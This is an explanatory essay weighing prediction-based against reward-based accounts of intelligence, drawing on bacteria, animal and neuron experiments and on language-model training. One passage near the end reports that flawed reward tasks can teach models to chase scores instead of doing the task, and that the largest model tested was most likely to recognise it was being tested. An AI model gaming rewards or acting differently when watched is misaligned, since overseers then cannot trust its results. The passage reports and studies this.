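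Novelty search may not be a third position, since it has an objective. Lehman and Stanley write that their method "explicitly maximizes novelty". It has no fixed destination, because the value of a finishing point depends on which points the search has already reached, much as the value of the light at the fork depends on what the animal already knows. If the archive counts as part of the state, novelty search fits the optimisation account. The experiments do less damage to that account than to a common assumption about how to use it, namely that the best way to reach a goal is to reward getting closer to it.

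### New, but learnable

Novelty alone is a poor standard for thought, as anyone can produce endless new strings of random letters. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, add a second condition. They imagine a system that produces a series of things, such as designs or proofs, and an observer who tries to predict them. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting item T after seeing the first t items. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

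- **Novelty.** For any t and any later item T, there is an item T′ after T with a larger expected ℓ(t, T′).
- **Learnability.** For any item T, the expected ℓ(t, T) falls as t increases.

Suppose a student has read ten papers by a research group. From those ten, the student predicts the eleventh paper with an error of 2 bits, the twentieth with an error of 5 and the fortieth with an error of 9, so later papers are harder to predict. But after reading the first 19, the student predicts the twentieth with an error of only 2 bits. If both patterns continue, the group's work is open-ended for this student.

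A screen of random noise is not open-ended, because it stops being novel once the observer has learned the probabilities. If someone keeps switching the screen to a new and unrelated kind of noise, it is not learnable, because the earlier kinds don't help the observer predict the next. Whether something is open-ended also depends on the observer. In an example by Hughes and colleagues, a series of aircraft designs is open-ended for an engineering student, but not for a mouse, which cannot learn from the designs, or for an alien with vast knowledge of aircraft, who finds nothing new in them.

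The definition helps compare the two accounts because it uses prediction error throughout. Learnability means that the observer keeps reducing uncertainty, and novelty means that there is always more to reduce. An agent that only reduced its uncertainty could therefore study mathematics for ever, as long as mathematics kept surprising it in ways it could learn from. This explains the well-fed mathematician better than the farmer's long-range allostasis does, and it also explains what such an agent would find outside a dark room. Hughes and colleagues suggest that a series of insights, each surprising to the thinker and each preparing for the next, would be an open-ended system that observes itself.

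The definition doesn't explain why the observer cares about proofs rather than typefaces. Hughes and colleagues leave that to the choice of error measure, so a student who ignores a paper's font does not count errors about fonts. This choice serves the same purpose as a preference distribution or a reward, and neither of the definition's conditions determines it.

No one can observe a system forever, so Hughes and colleagues also define open-endedness up to a time limit. Their example is AdA, an agent that DeepMind trained on a space of 25 billion simulated tasks. Its new abilities began to level off after about a month of training, because the tasks were not rich enough and the agent's network was too small. A person reading ever harder encyclopedia articles also reaches a limit, because they eventually forget the early ones and reading more no longer makes the next article easier. Hughes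 and colleagues think that human technology escapes this limit because people compress what they know into forms that a society can remember.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, built in 2025 by Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and others, applies some of these ideas to a coding agent that rewrites its own program. It stores every working version in an archive, rather than only the best one, and gives even mediocre versions a chance to produce descendants. Over 80 rounds, its success rate on a set of real software problems rose from 20% to 50%, and it did significantly better than a variant without the open-ended archive. Some ancestors of the best version had scored worse than their own parents, as one would expect if progress sometimes requires getting worse first.

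The system is only a partial test of open-endedness because it combined an objective with exploration, favouring both high-scoring and neglected versions. Its score also cannot exceed 100%, so an observer who followed only the score would find no more surprises once the agent had solved every problem. An observer who read the programs might keep learning for longer, but 80 rounds are far too few to tell.

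### Bacteria that keep improving

The longest test of whether improvement eventually stops is an evolution experiment in Richard Lenski's laboratory, which has kept 12 populations of *E. coli* in the same conditions for decades. Every day, researchers move a hundredth of each culture into fresh medium with a little glucose, and the bacteria multiply until the glucose is gone, which takes about 6.6 generations. The researchers freeze samples every 500 generations so they can later make old and new bacteria compete. They measure fitness as the ratio of the competitors' growth rates.

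In 2013, Wiser and colleagues compared two formulas for average fitness w, relative to the original strain, after t generations. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, give the fitted versions:

- With a ceiling: w = 1 + 0.7007 × t / (t + 4431)
- Without a ceiling: w = (0.00515 × t + 1)^0.0950

The first formula can never give a fitness above 1.70. The second passes that value at about 52,000 generations and keeps rising, reaching 1.72 at 60,000 and 2.25 at a million. In the long run, each doubling of fitness takes about 1,500 times as many generations as the last. Both formulas fitted the first 50,000 generations well, but the one without a ceiling fitted much better. When fitted to only the first 20,000 generations, it also predicted later results accurately, whereas the formula with a ceiling predicted too little improvement.

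Lenski and colleagues then checked the predictions against new data from more than 1,100 competitions between bacteria from nine of the populations. Between 40,000 and 60,000 generations, the formula with a ceiling predicted a gain of 1.3% and the formula without one predicted 3.9%. The actual gain was 5.1%.

A curve that fits 60,000 generations cannot prove that there is no limit, and a formula with a higher or more distant ceiling might fit as well. The reason for the slowdown is also uncertain. *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) finds that the slowing curve alone does little to distinguish between models of how mutations combine. The numbers also depend on how fitness is defined. Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, show that the choice between standard definitions can change the size of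 a mutation's effect and even which of two mutants ranks higher.

Still, the experiment is good evidence that a simple, unchanging test can keep producing improvements for a very long time. Many biologists had assumed that organisms in a constant environment would eventually run out of ways to improve. The result supports the optimisation account's claim that an objective with no maximum can drive an endless process, at least in evolution. It is much less direct evidence about thinking, because the bacteria were not trying to raise their population's average fitness.

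One population also changed in a way that a curve of growth rates does not capture. The medium contains citrate, which the researchers add for chemical reasons and which the original strain could not use as food in these conditions. The conditions stayed the same, but after tens of thousands of generations this population evolved the ability to grow on citrate. None of the other 11 has done so. Lenski and colleagues could not include it among the nine populations they measured, because the standard competition no longer works for it.

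## What do experiments on animals and living neurons show?

### Reward as the relief of a need

Lenski's bacteria have no nervous system, so they cannot show how a brain pursues its goals. Animals learn which actions bring reward, and they also keep variables such as blood sugar within narrow limits. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, combine these two abilities in one theory. An animal's drive, D, measures how far its internal state is from the set point. The reward from an outcome is the amount by which it lowers the drive:

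reward = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose the drive, D, is the squared distance between an animal's blood sugar and its set point. The set point is 10, the animal's level is 6, and each meal raises the level by 3. The first meal lowers the drive from 16 to 1, which gives a reward of 15. The second meal takes the level to 12 and raises the drive to 4, which gives a reward of −3. The same food is rewarding at first and then punishing, so the animal should stop after one meal.

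This partly answers Glukhov's complaint about rewards that grow to fit the behaviour, because a physiologist can measure blood sugar before seeing what the animal does. It also allows a short proof that seeking reward and staying near the set point are the same goal. Let D₀ be the drive at the start, D₁ the drive after one step and so on, and let γ be a discount factor below 1. The total discounted reward is:

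(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Every drive after the first appears twice. D₁, for example, appears as −D₁ and then as +γD₁, which together make −(1 − γ)D₁. Collecting the terms gives:

total discounted reward = D₀ − (1 − γ) × (D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The last bracket is the total discounted deviation from the set point. The animal cannot change D₀, and 1 − γ is positive, so the plan with the most reward also has the least deviation. Keramati and Gutkin prove this for paths that end at the set point, but it also holds for endless paths if the drive has an upper limit.

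If the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the animal at level 6 eats two snacks of +2 straight away, its total reward is 12 + 0.9 × 4 = 15.6. If it waits one step first, the total is 14.04. Without discounting, both plans give 16. So does a plan in which the animal nearly starves before it eats, because the reward for recovering cancels the penalty for the decline. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals need to discount the future to stay healthy, but that conclusion depends on their definition of reward. For the thermostat in the first section, whose reward at each step was minus the squared error, heating promptly increases the total reward even without discounting.

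The theory combines the goal of the regulation account with the method of the optimisation account. Keramati and Gutkin also equate drive with surprisal, using the same conversion that turns utilities into probabilities.

### Where animals fit the theory

With several needs, the drive is (|d₁|ⁿ + |d₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m), where each d is the distance of one variable from its set point and n > m > 1. One need can then make it much less rewarding to meet another. If n is 4 and m is 3, food that removes a shortfall of 2 is worth 2.52 to an animal that isn't thirsty, but only 0.27 to one that is also 3 units short of water. Consistent with this, hunger inhibits sexual behaviour, and a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus. The theory also predicts that hungrier animals will work harder for food and that animals will avoid risk, because one large deviation is worse than several small ones.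 These successes are only modest evidence, since Keramati and Gutkin chose n and m to allow them, and a reward maximiser with a suitable utility function would behave the same way.

In a better test, rats received alcohol after a distinctive cue. Alcohol lowers body temperature, but over eight days the drop gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the cue came without the alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal. They had evidently learned to warm themselves in advance. A simulated homeostatic learner acquired the same response, because warming up early reduced the later deviation. A regulator that responds only after an error could not do this, but one that acts in advance (allostasis) could, and so could a reward maximiser rewarded for a normal temperature. Keramati and Gutkin expect animals to learn arbitrary actions for the same purpose, such as pressing a lever for warmth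 when a cue predicts cold. They contrast this with theories that treat anticipation as only a reflex.

Learning by trial is dangerous if some states are fatal. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an agent that started 30 units from its set point with no prior knowledge and moved one unit at a time. It had only about a one in a thousand chance of starting with ten wrong moves in a row, so it usually moved back towards the set point and learned that this was rewarding. In a million steps, it never went more than 40 units from the set point. The agent was safe because its steps were small enough for it to learn from wrong moves, whereas an animal at the edge of a cliff can die from its first one.

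### Where they depart from it

In a 1969 experiment, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that delivered the same amount straight to the stomach. If reward were the actual fall in drive, both keys should have worked. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain estimates the fall from taste and other sensations in the mouth, which would also explain why animals like saccharin, a sweetener with no calories. The animals stopped drinking based on the total amount of water they received, whichever route it took. Animals therefore seem to use taste to learn what to seek, and the body's actual state to decide when to stop. Basing reward on estimates weakens the proof that seeking reward keeps the body stable, because it now holds only if the estimates are right on average.

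The regulation account has to be modified again to explain overeating. Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus for very tasty food that doesn't depend on need, so the account now includes a reward that doesn't regulate anything. If each meal in the earlier example earns an extra 6, the second meal earns 3 instead of −3, and the animal eats it. The bonus has the same effect as raising the set point from 10 to 11. An optimisation theorist could have predicted overeating easily, because that account doesn't require tasty food to be good for the body.

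### A cue that changed its value overnight

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested whether an animal has to experience an outcome as good before wanting it. They trained 12 rats with metal levers that emerged from the wall with a sound. When one lever emerged, a salt solution about three times as salty as seawater flowed into the rat's mouth through a tube. A second lever was followed by sugar solution and a third by nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever but turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

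The researchers then gave the rats injections that made their bodies react as if they were short of salt, a state they had never been in. The next day, the levers appeared without any solution. The rats approached the salt lever on its first appearance, then sniffed and nibbled it, although the salt had always disgusted them. They pressed it more than ten times as often as on any earlier day. Their interest in the other two levers did not increase. Once their salt balance had returned to normal, they were much less attracted to the salt lever.

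The homeostatic formula gives this reversal. Suppose the set point for salt is 10 and the lever predicts a rise of 3. At a level of 10, the salt would raise the drive from 0 to 9, so the lever is worth −9. At a level of 6, the lever is worth 15, like the first meal. A learner that stored only the lever's past value would keep avoiding it until it had tasted the salt again. The rats must have remembered that the lever meant salt and worked out its value from their present state.

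The regulation account predicts this more naturally. An optimisation account can also predict it if the reward depends on the body's state and the agent can evaluate an outcome it has never enjoyed. The experiment rules out the simpler and very influential theory that a cue's value depends only on the value of past outcomes that followed it.

However, Robinson and Berridge note that in earlier experiments, salt-deprived rats did not take actions that would have earned salt until they had tasted it while deprived. A homeostatic learner with a full model of its world would have revalued the actions as well as the cue. The rats' ability seems narrower and dependent on the presence of a distinctive cue.

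Robinson and Berridge explain the result with a model from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009). The model takes a cue's learned value and adds the logarithm of a factor that reflects the animal's current state. If the animal is in the same state as when it learned the value, the factor is 1, so its logarithm is 0 and adds nothing. Keramati and Gutkin object that such a model cannot explain why rats warm themselves before the alcohol arrives, because their bodies are still in the normal state.

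### What dopamine signals

The best evidence that brains learn from reward comes from neurons in the midbrain that release dopamine. Reinforcement learning programs often learn from a reward prediction error:

error = reward now + γ × predicted future reward − what the agent had predicted

Suppose a monkey has learned that a light means 1 ml of juice. Ignoring discounting, the predicted reward rises from 0 to 1 when the light comes on unexpectedly, so the prediction error is 1. The error is 0 when the juice arrives as predicted and −1 if it doesn't arrive. Dopamine neurons follow this pattern, firing in a burst at the light, changing little at the expected juice and firing less when the juice is missing. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* (2023) traces the finding to recordings in monkeys by Wolfram Schultz and colleagues. Naoshige Uchida's laboratory later strengthened the finding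 by using light to confirm that the recorded cells were dopamine neurons.

Dopamine neurons respond in opposite ways to unexpected juice and to an unexpected lack of it, even though the two events may have the same surprisal. The neurons seem to register whether things are better or worse than expected, which surprisal alone does not measure. One could have predicted from the regulation account that the brain would signal prediction errors, but probably not that the signal would have this form. The finding therefore gives the optimisation account evidence about mechanism, which it often lacks.

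The error formula doesn't specify what counts as a reward, though, and that depends partly on the state of the body. Keramati and Gutkin describe evidence that ghrelin, a hormone linked to hunger, excites dopamine neurons, while leptin and insulin, which reflect the body's reserves, inhibit them. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) found that dopamine neurons respond differently to salt when an animal is short of it. But when the researchers blocked dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, a major target of these neurons, the animals' appetite for salt did not change. Dopamine there may help animals learn about salt without being necessary for wanting it.

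Friston and others propose instead that dopamine signals confidence. In active inference, an agent can weight its plans' scores by a number called precision before it chooses. If one plan scores 1 point more than another, the agent chooses it 73% of the time at a precision of 1 and 95% of the time at a precision of 3. A cue for food makes the agent more confident that its plans will lead to preferred outcomes, so dopamine should rise, and bad news should make it fall. Dopamine should also rise and fall this way under the reward account, so ordinary experiments with juice can't easily distinguish the two.

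The scaling of dopamine responses is consistent with both confidence and reward learning. Schultz (2010) reports in *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* that the response is scaled in standard deviations. Suppose a monkey gets 0.1 ml more juice than expected. This is an error of two standard deviations if the amount usually varies by 0.05 ml, but only half of one if it usually varies by 0.2 ml. The plain error formula gives 0.1 in both cases. The scaling fits a role for confidence because predictive theories of the brain routinely give errors more weight when predictions are precise. It is also useful to a reward learner. Tobler, Fiorillo and Schultz argue in *Adaptive Coding of Reward Value by Dopamine Neurons* that it lets neurons with a limited range of responses distinguish between the most likely rewards.

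Other experiments on rats and people suggest that dopamine also carries information about features of a reward that don't affect its value, such as its flavour. A single number for reward would not change when only the flavour did, so these results count against the simplest version of the reward account. They don't clearly favour the confidence account either, since a change of flavour need not affect whether the animal's plans will succeed. A test could separate the two accounts by holding the expected reward constant while changing something else that has value under active inference, such as information.

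### Monkeys that chose early news

In *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards* (Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka, 2009), two monkeys chose between two coloured targets by looking at one of them. A few seconds later they received either a large drink of water (about 1 ml) or a tiny one (0.04 ml). The two sizes were equally likely whichever target the monkey chose. Choosing one colour produced a symbol that showed which drink was coming, while the symbol that followed the other colour was random.

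One monkey chose the informative colour about 80% of the time and the other nearly always. Knowing early might have helped them prepare to swallow, so the researchers ran a second version in which an informative symbol always appeared well before the water. The monkeys chose only whether to get the news immediately or slightly later. Both still preferred to get it immediately, and both switched colours when the researchers swapped the colours' meanings.

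A maximiser of water has no reason to care, because the news changes neither the amount of water nor when it arrives. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka add that some standard reinforcement learning models would actually avoid the news. It may seem that active inference predicted the result, since learning which of two equally likely drinks is coming provides 0.69 nats of information. But the monkey gets the same 0.69 nats when the water arrives, whichever target it chose. An agent that scores the whole sequence correctly should therefore be indifferent too, unless it discounts later information. (The common version of active inference would prefer the news, but only because it counts information twice, as it did at the fork.)

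Both accounts therefore need an addition, which could be a dislike of spending time in uncertainty for the regulation account and the pleasure of looking forward to something for the optimisation account. Suppose a large and a small drink are equally likely, and that waiting is worth 3 when the drink is known to be large, −1 when it is known to be small and 0 when its size is unknown. Early news is then worth 1 on average. *The value of what's to come* (2020) develops a model of this kind, in which a pleasant surprise makes the wait more enjoyable. The two explanations could predict different behaviour if every outcome were unpleasant, because an animal that dislikes uncertainty would still want to know, while one that enjoys anticipation would have little to look forward to.

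*The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* (2016) notes that birds even appear willing to give up food for early news. Birds that do this are not maximising food, though they may be maximising something that includes news or anticipation. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka suggest why evolution might have made information rewarding. Animals learn faster when cues predict their rewards, so an animal that seeks out such cues may get more food and water in the long run. On this view, valuing information helps maximise reward over a lifetime even when it makes no difference on a particular day. Keramati and Gutkin's theory does not yet include such an explanation, and they list novelty and social contact among the rewards it doesn't cover.

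The researchers also recorded from 47 neurons they identified as probably dopaminergic. On average, these neurons responded more strongly to the target that led to news than to the other target. The difference was larger in the monkey with the stronger preference, and in the other monkey it was larger on days when that monkey's preference was stronger. An error signal for water alone would not show this pattern. An error signal for a broader reward that includes news would show it, as would a confidence signal if news makes a plan better.

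The symbol for a small drink removed all the monkey's uncertainty about the reward, yet it inhibited the dopamine neurons. If dopamine signalled confidence in forecasts, its level should have risen. Dopamine could still signal confidence that one's plans will lead to preferred outcomes, but that confidence depends on what the animal wants, so it is much closer to predicted reward.

### Neurons that played Pong

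The DishBrain experiment tested the regulation account on neurons that had no body to regulate. For *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world* (2022), Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues grew cortical neurons from mouse embryos and human stem cells on a chip covered with electrodes. They connected the chip to a version of the video game Pong, in which a paddle must intercept a moving ball. Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position. The location of the pulses showed the ball's height, and their rate rose from 4 to 40 per second as the ball approached the paddle. Activity in some areas of the culture moved the paddle up, and activity in others moved it down.

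After a hit, all eight electrodes delivered the same regular pulses for a tenth of a second. After a miss, the culture received four seconds of pulses at random places and times, and the ball then restarted in a random direction. The free energy principle suggests that neurons will act to avoid unpredictable input, so the cultures should learn to hit the ball.

The main experiment had 399 20-minute sessions, including 101 with mouse neurons and 138 with human neurons. The rest were controls: 80 with chips that held only culture fluid, 42 with neurons that moved the paddle but received no signals, and 38 with a program that moved it at random. Kagan and colleagues compared the first five minutes with the rest of the session. Rallies became longer only for the cultures that received signals, which ended up doing better than every control. The random program moved the paddle the most without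 doing better, so extra movement does not explain the improvement. Human neurons started out worse than most of the controls but ended up slightly better than mouse neurons.

A second experiment, with 486 sessions, varied the feedback.

| Condition | After a hit | After a miss | Longer rallies later in the session? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulus | Regular pulses | Random pulses, then a restart | Yes |
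| Silent | No extra pulses | Silence, then a restart | No significant change |
| No feedback | No extra pulses | The ball bounces and play continues | No significant change |

The cultures without feedback still received signals about the ball, so those signals alone were not enough for learning. The silent condition is harder to interpret. Silence is predictable, like a dark room, so a culture that only avoided unpredictable input might have tended to miss the ball. Kagan and colleagues answer that a miss still leads to an unpredictable restart. In the later part of the session, the silent cultures did better than those without feedback, but worse than those that received random pulses.

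The researchers also measured the entropy of the neurons' activity, as a stand-in for average surprisal. As they had predicted, it was lower during play than at rest and rose after random pulses. But it rose even higher after silence. If the cultures were learning to avoid high entropy in their own activity, they should have learned at least as well from silence as from random pulses. Kagan and colleagues acknowledge that the entropy of a culture's activity need not match that of its input, and describe their results as supportive but not conclusive.

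The bigger problem is that the signals for hits and misses differed in more than predictability. The random pulses had twice the voltage of the regular ones and went on for 40 times as long, so the cultures may have learned to avoid strong or prolonged disturbance. Kagan and colleagues themselves suggest that regular pulses could stabilise the connections between neurons while random pulses disrupt them. Activity patterns that led to hits would then tend to survive, whether or not the neurons predicted anything.

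A reward theorist could describe this as reward and punishment, but the optimisation account gave no reason to expect beforehand that regular pulses would be the reward. The regulation account did, so the result is some evidence for it. To test the idea properly, researchers could use the same voltage, duration and number of pulses after hits and misses, and vary only whether the pattern was predictable. They could then give half the cultures random pulses after hits and regular ones after misses. If the regulation account is right, those cultures should learn to miss.

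The learning was also limited. The cultures improved within a session but showed no robust improvement from one day to the next. The researchers did not assign cultures to conditions at random. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre (2022) found the work unsurprising and called the results "simple (albeit interesting and scientifically important) circuit responses".

The claim of sentience drew more criticism than the data. Thirty researchers published *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023). Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* that they had used "sentient" in a technical sense. Their original article defines it as being responsive to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes. They accepted that the article's introduction had left out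 earlier work the critics identified.

A follow-up, *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (2025), compares the sample efficiency of DishBrain cultures with that of deep reinforcement learners, programs that train artificial neural networks by reward. Sample efficiency is how much a learner improves for a given amount of experience. The comparison can't decide between the two accounts, because the cultures and programs differ in their hardware and learning rules, and perhaps also in their goals. A fairer test would train two copies of the same artificial network on Pong, one with points for hits and the other with DishBrain's regular and random pulses.

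## Do language models owe their intelligence to prediction or to reward?

Developers usually train a language model in two stages, first to predict text and then to earn reward. Each stage resembles one of the two accounts, so language models let us roughly compare what prediction and reward can each achieve. The comparison is only rough because nearly all the best models have gone through both stages, and the companies that build them publish little about either.

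### Two stages of training

In the first stage, pretraining, the model processes a huge amount of text and, at each point, gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. If the text reads "the kettle is on the stove" and the model gives "stove" a probability of 0.25, the surprisal of "stove" is 1.39 nats. The training program then adjusts the model slightly to make "stove" more probable in that context. Researchers call the average surprisal per token the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity. A log-perplexity of 0.69 is a perplexity of 2, which means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens.

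In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task and a program scores the result. In one common method, the model attempts the same maths problem several times. If two out of eight answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.25. Each right answer scores 0.75 above the average and each wrong one 0.25 below it. Training makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable, in proportion to these differences.

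Training on prediction and training on reward can favour different behaviour. If 70% of writers finish a proverb one way and 30% another, the ideal predictor gives the endings probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. A reward maximiser always produces whichever ending scores higher, even if the difference is tiny.

### Why a good predictor is a good compressor

A hypothetical weather diary has one word for each day. Half the entries are "sun", a quarter are "rain", an eighth are "snow" and an eighth are "fog". If every word has a two-bit code, 1,000 days take 2,000 bits. If the codes are 0 for sun, 10 for rain, 110 for snow and 111 for fog, the average falls to 1.75 bits per word, and the same 1,000 days take 1,750 bits. The length of each code is the word's surprisal in bits.

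A better forecaster can shorten the diary further. If a forecaster can use yesterday's entry to give one word a probability of 0.8, and is right that often, the average surprisal falls to 1.04 bits (with the other three words equally likely). Arithmetic coding can then store the 1,000 days in about 1,040 bits. The recipient runs the same forecaster to get the same probabilities and can recover the diary one word at a time. A code can also be turned into a forecaster, because using L bits for a word implies a probability of 2^(−L) for it. The recipient needs a copy of the forecaster too, so a 5,000-bit forecaster saves space only if the diary covers more than about 7,000 days.

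A model trained to predict text might acquire other abilities, because pretraining favours any skill that helps to predict what people have written. Suppose a document contains the line "347 × 28 = 9716". A model that can't multiply might give each digit of the answer a probability of 1/10, for a total loss of 13.3 bits. A model that can multiply would have a loss close to zero. But if only one token in 10,000 is a digit of this kind, learning to multiply lowers the average loss by only 0.0003 bits per token. A very small fall in average loss can therefore accompany a large change in ability, and it doesn't show which ability changed.

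### What perplexity has tracked

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which argues that progress in AI comes mainly from training better compressors. On this view, pretraining creates a model's abilities, and prompts or reinforcement learning then draw them out. Pachocki released the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on internal code excluded from training.

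| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Model | Ability that appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| About 0.76 | 2.1 | A model of 2026 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |

OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year before the results came. Pachocki expects further abilities of this importance at about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), says that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which values. Perplexity may therefore be a good measure of general progress but of little use for predicting what a model will be able to do.

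Pachocki lists four limits of the measure:

- Laboratories train and test their models on different data, so their figures are hard to compare.
- Predicting text well is not a task that anyone cares about for its own sake.
- The measure leaves out advances made after pretraining. The most important is chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its working before it answers.
- Nobody knows the lowest loss that is possible, because some of what people write is unpredictable.

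The share of avoidable error that an improvement removes depends on the minimum, which is unknown. A fall from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the avoidable error if the minimum is 0.6, but only a seventh if it is 0.2. Pachocki expects that near the minimum, smaller improvements in perplexity will bring larger gains in intelligence. The multiplication example suggests how this could happen, but the expectation also makes the theory harder to test, because a leap in ability could follow either a large or a small fall in loss.

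Even the same text can give different figures if models divide it into tokens differently. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a passage, with a total surprisal of 96 nats. If one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 120, their log-perplexities are 0.96 and 0.80, although they predict equally well. Mowshowitz reports a worry that OpenAI's graph may not correct for a change in tokenisation between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Microsoft avoided the problem by testing its MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's data, divided into the same tokens. It scored 0.819, close to the pretrained model behind GPT-5.6 Sol.

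Mowshowitz also questions whether lower perplexity caused the leap in mathematics, since so much else about the models was improving at the same time. Testing this would require comparing two models with the same reinforcement learning but different pretraining, and OpenAI has not published such a comparison.

### Ability without better prediction

The perplexity of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Mowshowitz concludes that the company's progress over those years came almost entirely from reasoning models and other work after pretraining. The main exception was GPT-4.5, a larger pretrained model.

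On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, GPT-3.5 scored about 119 and GPT-4 about 126, a gain of seven points while log-perplexity fell by 0.08. GPT-5.2 scored about 152, a further gain of 26 points with little change in perplexity.

Epoch AI also found that the best score on the index grew almost twice as fast in the two years from April 2024 as in the two years before. It notes that the acceleration roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. The match is loose, because OpenAI did not release its first reasoning model, o1-preview, until September 2024. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, similarly credits the turn to reinforcement learning with o1, o3 and GPT-5, and with large improvements in mathematics and software engineering.

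Pretraining then began to improve quickly again. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Pachocki attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in computing. The flat years therefore show that ability can rise a long way without better prediction, at least once a model predicts text as well as GPT-4 did, but they do not show that prediction had reached its limit.

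### Kaplan's objections

Pachocki proposed that laboratories agree on limits, based partly on perplexity, and not cross them until they can monitor their models better. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) by publishing the loss of Anthropic's own models. He calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but a poor basis for a limit.

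The first objection is that loss doesn't reflect what reinforcement learning adds. Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) gives the main figures, and a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives the rest. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. Each company measures loss on its own data, so the OpenAI and Anthropic losses are not comparable.

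| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4.5 predicted text better than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher. The model o1 scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o without predicting text any better. Better prediction and reinforcement learning therefore both raised scores, and reinforcement learning had the larger effect over this period. The comparison isn't controlled, because o1 also uses more computation on each answer and GPT-4.5 also had training after pretraining.

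In 2026, the capability scores of Anthropic's models rose as their loss fell. Between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, loss fell from 0.250 to 0.237 and the score rose from 169.9 to 179.4. An unreleased model from November had a loss of 0.225 and a score of 186.3. In Kaplan's summary, loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound.

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could easily make the loss look worse without weakening the finished product, for example by changing how the last part of pretraining works. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme case in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never produces the letter Z, because it gives Z a probability of zero, has infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, yet it could still be extremely capable. This example also counts against any theory that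 simply equates intelligence with low surprisal, because logarithmic scoring puts no limit on the penalty for a single confident mistake, even one that leaves nearly all of the model's other abilities intact.

The third objection is that a cap on pretraining could make models less safe. It would push laboratories towards smaller pretrained models with heavier reinforcement learning, and a flaw in one of thousands of reward tasks can teach a model to seek a high score instead of doing the task as intended. Anthropic put four models through the same later stages of training, and the ones with stronger pretraining misbehaved less in automated tests. The average misconduct score fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan treats this result as preliminary because the largest model was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested.

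### Does reinforcement learning add ability or draw it out?

GPT-4o's pretrained network may have contained every skill that o1 later used, so Kaplan's figures do not refute Pachocki's view that reinforcement learning draws out what a model has already learned. Yang Yue and colleagues tested this idea on smaller models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They gave each model many attempts at every problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded.

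On the first attempt, the models with reinforcement learning did better. With hundreds of attempts, the pretrained models caught up and often solved more problems. For example, a pretrained model might solve each of two problems 2% of the time, and reinforcement learning might raise its success on the first to 90% but lower its success on the second to zero. Its average on a single attempt would rise from 2% to 45%. Given 256 attempts, however, the pretrained model would have a 99% chance of solving each problem, while the model with reinforcement learning could solve only the first. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning made models find good answers more reliably but narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

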